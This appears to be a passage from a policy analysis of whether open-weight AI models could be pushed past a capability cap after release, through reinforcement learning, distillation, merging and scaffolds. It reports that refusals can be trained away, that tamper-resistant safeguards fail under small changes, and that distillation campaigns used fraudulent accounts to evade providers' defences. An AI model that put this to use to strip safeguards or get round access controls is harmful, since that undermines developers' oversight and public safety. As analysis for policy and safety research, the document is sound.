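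Companies provide better evidence on broad post-training of very large models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for any one token. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions with real tools. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public tests of programming work. Cursor considers these scores comparable to those of the best systems of the time. They don't show how much of the ability came from Cursor rather than Moonshot, but the model's scores on tasks held back from training improved steadily throughout the reinforcement learning, so at least some of it was added after Kimi K2.5's release.

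Moonshot itself provided a larger example when it trained the published Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when it launched in October. Moonshot had advantages that outsiders lack, such as its own data and knowledge of how it had trained K3, but the starting weights had been public for about three months, and someone with similar skill and chips could have tried the same thing. A regulator who measured K3 in July would have needed to leave a margin below the cap wide enough for that improvement.

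### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

Researchers disagree over whether further training teaches a model to do new things or only makes it do reliably what it could already do sometimes. They usually test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The 1% is called pass@1 and the 92% is called pass@256. Training that creates new ability should raise both, while training that only improves reliability should raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 unchanged.

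Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the second pattern, or something worse, when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions were clearly better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They concluded that the original model could already produce all the reasoning in the trained one, and that training narrowed its range.

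Two experiments fit this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared an original model with its trained version on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised the score from 10% to 19.3%. They let the original write the answers and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain with no other change.

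One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was right and a second model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The objection has some force in mathematics, where an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. But Yue and colleagues had checked the reasoning on some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the original model usually had at least one sound solution. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass all the tests.

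Another reply is that mathematics problems are the wrong test. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the results of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. They present this as proof that reinforcement learning expands what AI agents can do, but the difference is too small to prove it. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a split that chance alone would produce about one time in five. On mathematics, where they expected no change, the trained model gained three problems and lost three.

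The most useful experiment used models small enough for the researchers to control all of their training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten steps, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. Reinforcement learning on lengths already covered in pretraining raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones. Training on problems of 17 to 20 steps, which the model almost never solved, helped much less.

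This explains a good deal of the disagreement. The models that Yue and colleagues tested had already been trained on huge amounts of ordinary mathematics and code, so further training could improve little except their reliability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion, that training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but may also produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Cursor reports that both average scores and best-of-several scores rose as it trained Composer 2, a far larger model, on harder tasks than the academic studies used. Longer training also seems to help. In the study with the 29 problems, most of the early gain came from putting answers in the right format, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%.

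The edge of a model's ability also moves as it trains. Once a model can reliably solve 14-step problems, it may occasionally solve 17-step ones, and the next round of training can start there. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing new training problems in this way as the model improves, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a staged curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. Nobody has shown how far this can go before a model needs new knowledge or more weights.

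### What the dispute means for the margin

If further training only makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already solve, a regulator can estimate the most that training could add. Before release, testers would run the model 256 times on each task and count the task as solved if any run succeeded, on the assumption that outsiders could train the model to solve it every time. The margin would then be the difference between this higher score and the cap.

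A capability cap would need a wide margin to allow for further training. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that even the best left the trained model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) more than 40 percentage points below the original model's success rate within 256 attempts (pass@256). A better algorithm could therefore improve single-attempt performance a great deal without teaching the model anything new. Heavily trained models also have some of this room to improve. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it had 367 attempts at each.

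Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task without an error in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will succeed in about 61%. This would look like a difference in what the models can do, even if their knowledge were the same. A cap set at the level of top experts would concern such long projects, so better reliability alone could carry a model past it. Testers would also struggle to measure the limit, since they can't easily run a six-month research project 256 times.

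The evidence on balance suggests that training can create ability near the edge of a model's competence. If so, even this generous measurement gives no upper limit, because each round of training would change the set of problems the model sometimes solves. The margin would have to cover as many rounds as outsiders could afford during a stop of five to ten years, and a round of a million attempts costs about a thousandth as much as pretraining. The practical constraint would probably be the supply of hard problems that a program can check. This would limit training in law or management, but much less in programming and mathematics, the two fields most useful for building better AI.

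### Can developers make weights resist improvement?

A developer might reduce the gain from further training by publishing weights that are hard to train. Refusals don't do this, because outsiders can train them away, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also stresses. OpenAI's researchers cut gpt-oss-120b's refusals to nearly zero while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove the ability itself or make it hard to restore.

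The most promising method so far is to leave the relevant text out of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text on biological threats. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the removed material through fine-tuning as methods applied after pretraining did. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the resistance lasted through 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, with no loss of unrelated abilities. That is a strong result against an amateur, but for the model in the table above, 300 million tokens would be 0.003% of pretraining, and a state could use thousands of times more. The filtered models could also still use the missing facts when someone included them in the prompt.

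Partial filtering does much less. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The experiments with artificial arithmetic suggest why. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how often their models met one kind of problem in pretraining. Reinforcement learning could not build the skill later if such problems made up none of the data or 0.1% of it, but at 1% it could, even for the hardest versions. If large models behave similarly, a filter has to remove nearly all the relevant data to stop later training from building a skill.

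Filtering training data works less well for hacking than for biology. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement, presumably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Facts about a pathogen appear in a limited number of documents, whereas the skill of finding mistakes in code comes from reading and writing code of every kind.

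In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an outsider's fine-tuning and adjusts the model's weights so that the simulated attempt recovers less of the blocked ability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reported encouraging results, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) found that the protection could fail when testers made small changes to their fine-tuning method. Outsiders also have years to think of methods that the developer did not simulate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate the worst that realistic tampering could do.

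Modular training would collect a chosen kind of knowledge in a separate part of the weights, which the developer could delete before publishing the model. This could be more thorough than filtering if it also caught relevant knowledge in documents that a filter would miss. In July 2026, Anthropic called its recent work with the company AE Studio on modular training potentially promising for the safety of open-weight models, but gave no results in its statement. Someone with the published weights could still train the model on text about the missing subject, and testing would have to measure how much that would cost.

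All these methods start with a list of subjects to block, but a cap limits general abilities such as planning, reasoning, learning from mistakes and finishing long pieces of work. Models acquire these abilities from nearly all their training text, so filtering out enough text to weaken them would produce a weaker model overall. That would widen the margin below the cap, but a smaller training run would do the same for less money. A developer could in principle try to make weights resist every kind of further training. This would suit a cap better, but businesses and researchers could no longer adapt the models to their own work, which is much of the reason people want open weights. The tamper-resistance research described here targets particular harmful uses, and none of it shows that a large model can resist training in general.

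A developer could still try to remove only the model's knowledge of AI research, which is the most dangerous thing a near-ceiling model could do for a covert project. Judging by the results in biology, this might slow the project down if the filter were thorough. But AI research is probably more like hacking, because it consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments, all skills that a useful general model needs. The specialised knowledge is mostly in published papers and public code, and a project with its own chips could train the model on them.

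## Can ability be copied or combined from other models?

A developer can copy much of a stronger model's ability by training a weaker one on its answers. In January 2025 this closed most of the gap in ability between a model with 32 billion weights and a far larger one, using less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the smaller model. Copying on its own tends to produce models no better than the original, so under a cap it would mostly bring more models up to the cap. Exceeding the cap takes a further step, usually reinforcement learning. Developers can also combine related models by doing arithmetic on their weights, which takes almost no compute but usually adds little ability.

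### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". A developer starts with a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The teacher answers each one, often several times, and writes out its reasoning if the developer can get it to. A program then removes wrong, garbled or repetitive answers, which is easy when the problem has a known solution and much harder when the answer is an essay. The developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning except that a machine wrote the examples.

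Distillation originally meant only training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 93% and "Sydney" 5%, which is more information than the single word "Canberra". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that companies selling access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the text alone. But anyone with a model's weights can compute all of them. A model near the capability cap would therefore be a better teacher if its weights were published than if a company only sold access to it.

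### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models. R1 has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for any one token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The company applied no reinforcement learning to the smaller models. One of them started from Qwen2.5-32B, the model family that Muennighoff and colleagues used in the experiment with 1,000 examples, so the results can be compared.

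| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | Doctoral-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own post-trained version | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 of Gemini's answers | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 800,000 of R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| *R1, the teacher* | *79.8%* | *71.5%* |

The first row closely approximates the score before distillation, but DeepSeek did not start from exactly that version. Copying R1 worked far better than DeepSeek's run of more than 10,000 reinforcement learning steps on the same base. The student still scored seven points below its teacher in mathematics and nine below in science.

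Smaller students lost more. One with 7 billion weights scored 55.5% in mathematics and 49.1% in science, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Even the smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in mathematics, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%, but it fell well short of GPT-4o's 49.9% in science. A small model seems to hold a way of working through problems more easily than a large store of facts.

Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Generating them would have taken R1 about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and each training pass would have taken the 32-billion-weight student about 8 × 10²⁰. Three passes would bring the total to under 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ for the student's pretraining. DeepSeek must have generated more answers than it kept, so the real total is somewhat higher.

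The student also needs only about a twentieth of the memory that R1 does. A covert project with a few hidden chips might struggle to load a near-ceiling model with trillions of weights. If it could borrow a larger machine long enough to distil that model into a smaller one, it could run many copies of the smaller model, though they would be somewhat less capable.

### The reported campaigns

DeepSeek was copying its own model, but the dispute in 2026 has been about companies copying their competitors' models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Most of the traffic targeted programming, tool use and long multi-step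 tasks.

According to Anthropic, the companies could train directly on Claude's answers or have Claude write tasks for their own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response. Those reconstructions would supply training data that Anthropic does not normally give out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

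According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The total is more than nine times that of the three earlier campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class, the most capable that Anthropic makes.

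OpenAI has made similar complaints. In a February memo to a congressional committee, it accused DeepSeek of "free-riding" on American models and of using new, disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). On 30 September, it also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The strongest official claim is in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The advisory's account of DeepSeek is harder to follow. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to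 train R1 and its base model, V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions of its models, which the advisory doesn't distinguish from the originals.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages it collected contained some.

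The point about common practice has some support. Elon Musk testified in an American court that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and said that AI companies generally did this (DSHR's Blog, 2026). The evidence against particular models is weaker than the evidence of heavy traffic. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers pointed to a lack of proof that Moonshot had distilled K3, though they spoke two months before the agencies published their advisory. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a commentator who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories objects that many people in Washington now accuse the whole country of what Anthropic had alleged of three companies.

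Anthropic says it traced accounts to named staff through technical records, but it hasn't published those records. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse. Large-scale copying probably happened, since several accusers describe the same pattern. It's much less clear how much the copying contributed to the resulting models.

### How much did copying add?

Epoch AI estimated how much compute distillation saves. Judging by models distilled from R1, it can cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times in science and by hundreds of times or more in mathematics. These figures exaggerate the general benefit, because developers choose what to distil with these tests in mind, so Epoch AI also looked at broader cases. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation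 was only one of several parts of its training, so it must have accounted for less than a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but less than tenfold.

A gain of that size might close most of a fivefold margin, if the teacher were a model at the ceiling.

Lambert is more doubtful and doesn't think distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities. He estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, which he worked on. That is enough to improve post-training noticeably, but he notes that data from a strong teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse for reasons nobody can predict. He expects the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek to have had a negligible effect.

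*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains why copying may matter less than it did. Copied answers mainly help a model succeed occasionally, which reinforcement learning needs to get started. The large gains come afterwards, when the model trains on its own attempts. On this view, losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers somewhat but not stop them. They could pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American companies pay experts at home, or have the model generate its own.

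Two cases suggest that a model can learn to reason without a teacher model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, with reinforcement learning and no worked examples, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 without distillation from other companies' models. The Zyphra researcher doubts that Microsoft removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its training text, because so much of it is now on the web. That objection applies less to another DeepSeek experiment, which used the same reinforcement learning on a mathematics model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba had published in August 2024, before any reasoning model was available to copy. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version.

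These findings are reasonably consistent. A developer with enough chips and skill can build a model with strong reasoning on its own, and distillation lets it do so sooner and with less compute.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

Imitation alone limits a student model to the ability of its teacher model. Fine-tuning adjusts the student to predict what the teacher would write, and the student's error is lowest when its probabilities exactly match the teacher's. If the teacher solves a problem in 60% of attempts, a perfect imitator does too. If the student finds a better method and writes something different as a result, training counts the difference as an error and pushes the student back toward the teacher's answer. Most students end up less capable than their teachers, because they have fewer weights or because the examples didn't cover everything the teacher could do.

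Anthropic said in July 2026 that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but could not make them equal or better. CNAS says such methods let Chinese developers remain "an even faster follower". A White House memorandum from April, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), says that copies do not reproduce the original's full performance. But much of the remaining gap exists because the frontier advances while followers copy, and a cap would stop that advance.

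Lebovic argues that the memorandum's claim is no longer always true, and gives the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. One model's strength in one field doesn't settle the question, particularly since Z.ai would have trained GLM-5.1 in other ways too. Three other ways past the limit are better understood.

**Filtering.** A student that trains only on the teacher's successful attempts imitates the teacher at its best. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem 25% of the time. It has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸), so a developer can collect correct solutions to about nine in ten such problems. A student that learns from them may solve similar problems far more often than the teacher does. A student could improve on R1 this way, because R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts.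 A developer who didn't know the correct answers could keep the answer R1 gave most often, which was right 86.7% of the time.

Partway through making R1, DeepSeek generated answers with the model, filtered out the bad ones and fine-tuned on the rest together with some general material. The score on hard programming problems rose modestly, from 30.4% to 33.2%, while the score on medium ones fell by 0.3 points. Lambert gives a larger example from Anthropic, whose mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its big Claude Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus, but Sonnet was also the newer model, so better training methods may account for part of it.

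Filtering can't find solutions that the teacher never produces. GPT-4o's most common answer in 64 attempts was right on 13.4% of AIME problems, barely better than its single-attempt score. Reinforcement learning that only makes a model more reliable has much the same limit.

A student model can learn from several teachers, such as programming from one and science from another. If one teacher scores 80 in programming and 60 in science, and a second has the reverse scores, both average 70. A student that copied the better teacher in each subject would average 80 without beating either teacher in its best subject. If a government defined its cap as an average across many tests, the student could exceed the cap even though both teachers were under it. The American agencies say Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each model, and the models they list for Moonshot include versions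 of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

A model may benefit from several teachers even within one subject. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When the model always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a level of about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so their most common move is often better than a typical weak player's move. The advantage disappeared when the training games included players rated up to 1,500, perhaps because their mistakes were less varied. Language models train on similar text and often on each other's outputs, so their mistakes probably overlap more than those of amateur chess players.

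DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the models it distilled from R1, though it said that doing so could improve them substantially. The Chinese company Skywork then tried it. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming to DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model, which has about a twentieth of R1's weights. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 72.6% to 82.2%, above R1's 79.8%, though it stayed slightly behind R1 in programming. Skywork achieved this within about four months of R1's release.

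But R1 was an early reasoning model, and DeepSeek soon raised its score well past Skywork's with more training. A near-ceiling model would probably have less room to improve, for the reasons that OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggested. The part of the gain that went beyond the teacher came from reinforcement learning, which a group with the teacher's weights could have applied to the teacher directly. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

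Distillation therefore poses a larger risk of open models reaching the ceiling than of their passing it. Reaching the ceiling takes little compute and a teacher model that will answer questions. Passing it takes either problems whose answers a program can check or teachers with different strengths, and then much more work. The two risks are connected, though, because a student model at the ceiling would pass it with any further gain.

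Distillation also weakens a rule that only forbids publishing the weights of models near the cap, because a developer elsewhere could train a model on a private model's outputs and publish the new model's weights. The investment firm Sequoia Capital describes something like this already happening, with Chinese models acquiring some of the ability of leading Western models and Western developers then building on those Chinese models.

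### Merging

Merging combines models without further training. The simplest method averages each weight in one model with its counterpart in another, which requires the two models to have the same structure. This can work when both are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Averaging then preserves what the two versions have in common and cancels out some of the accidental errors in each.

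Another version adds differences. An engineer subtracts the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights, which leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made. The engineer can do this for several fine-tuned models and add all the changes to the base:

*merged = base + a × (mathematics model − base) + b × (programming model − base)*

The numbers *a* and *b* determine how strongly each set of changes applies. If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the mathematics model and 0.47 in the programming model, then with *a* and *b* both equal to 1 the merged weight is 0.53. The two changes partly cancel, and if this happens to many important weights, the merged model may be worse at both subjects. More elaborate methods drop the smallest changes and resolve conflicts in direction before adding the rest.

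Someone still has to choose the proportions, which may differ from layer to layer. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba et al., 2024) automated the choice. A program created many recipes, tested each merged model on a small set of problems and made new recipes by varying the best ones. It combined a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, all with 7 billion weights and descended from the same base model. On a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, the three parents scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. A further search over the order in which text passed through the parents' layers raised the score to 55.2%.

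That is a large gain, but the test was unusually favourable. Two parents were good at the mathematics and the third at the language, and the task needed both. Later gains on strong models have been smaller. In *Souper-Model* (2025), researchers at Meta chose models that were good at different parts of a test of tool use and averaged them in unequal proportions. Their merged model with 70 billion weights scored 80.7%, compared with 78.6% for the best of the original models.

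Combining the weights of existing models takes almost no compute. Averaging two models with 100 billion weights each takes around 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, about as much as generating two tokens. Searching for a good recipe takes more because the program has to test each candidate. Testing a thousand recipes at that model size, each on 250 problems with 500-token answers, would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 1/240,000 of the model's pretraining compute.

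The main limit is that the models must be closely related. Separately pretrained models may learn similar skills but store them in different places. If position 12 helps one model recognise French and helps another match brackets in code, averaging the two helps with neither. A developer can't simply average Kimi with GLM or DeepSeek, and these models also have different structures. Combining them requires distillation, which needs only their outputs.

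Large developers also merge models before release. ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains from averaging successive saved copies of a model during pretraining, including for models with more than 100 billion weights. Outsiders will gain less from merging if the developer has already done this. They may gain more by merging specialised versions that appear after release, because each adds training the original never had. A developer that plans to publish several versions of a near-ceiling model could first merge them and test the results at little cost, but it couldn't test merges with versions that other people make later.

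## How much can tools, search and longer running add without training?

The software around a model can greatly raise its measured ability without changing the weights. In November 2026, OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on a test of unfamiliar puzzle games under one setup and 100% under another. Anyone who holds a model's weights can make such changes cheaply. The gains tend to be large where a program can check the work, and small where the developer has already built the skill into the model.

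### What a scaffold does

A language model on its own can't open a file, run a program or retain information between runs. A scaffold, often called a harness, adds these abilities by running the model in a loop. On a programming task, it sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a file viewer and a test runner. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

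A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold also has to manage the model's memory. It can drop the oldest text, save notes the model chooses to keep, or have the model summarise the text so far and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Many scaffolds also have the model write a plan first, then give the parts to separate copies of it. Others give several copies the same task, then run tests or use another copy to pick the best result.

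Nearly all of these methods use more inference compute, because the model produces more tokens per task. The extra tokens can go into longer reasoning, where each step builds on the last, or into more attempts. Additional attempts have diminishing returns. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, going from 100 attempts to 200 raises its chance of at least one success from 63% to 87%, but going to 400 raises it only to 98%.

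### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) calculated compute-equivalent gains for techniques of this kind that others had published, to compare them with each other and with larger training runs. If a model trained with compute *C* and given a scaffold scores as high as a model of the same family trained with compute *C′* and given no scaffold, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

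One of their cases is an agent called LATS, which writes code, tests it, reflects on the failures and continues from the most promising attempt. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 given only a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute, but LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute per problem.

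| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some tests, less on others | Up to 10 times |
| LATS | Over 10 in programming | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 in factual knowledge and mathematics, none in translation | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 200 times |

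The last two also need a little training, using about 0.1% and 0.05% of the original compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Their estimate of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering test rests on two data points. The unit also can't measure some gains that matter for a cap. If a plain model can't do a task at all, such as running a chemistry experiment through a robot, no amount of extra training compute gives a comparison.

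These estimates describe models from 2020 to 2023 and are probably too high for the same techniques today. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they repeated the calculation on newer models, and current models reason this way without being prompted to. Later experiments mostly report scores, which are hard to convert into equivalent training compute because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's estimate for distillation is newer and in a similar unit, but distillation involves training.

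A rougher way to measure a scaffold's gain is by how long plain models take to match it. By December 2025, the company Poetiq had built a scaffold on Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro that solved 54% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at $30 each, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests. The best plain model then, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% at $2.20 each. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On this test, the scaffold was therefore worth at most six months of frontier progress, and each puzzle cost about 14 times as much as with Opus 4.5.

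### The same weights with a better memory

The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares how many moves the model makes with how many people make.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the test's scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the earliest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, which its own products use, the score on the public games rose from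 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of the closed GPT-6 Astra in September found a similar effect. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only notes that it chose to write. In the adapted setup it kept its reasoning between moves and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs, with the costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

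| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none still beat the standard setup at maximum effort by 34 points, a comparison The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also makes. Every adapted run cost less than every standard run. Ability can therefore increase without more inference compute, and a regulator who watched only spending would have missed the change.

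The gap was smaller for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for the model, which were 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one.

At least some of these 30 points are better described as ability that the standard setup took away than as ability that the adapted setup added, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and its customers use them that way. For a capability cap, though, the effect is the same as that of a post-release gain. A regulator who tested only in the standard setup would believe that the model was further below the cap than it is.

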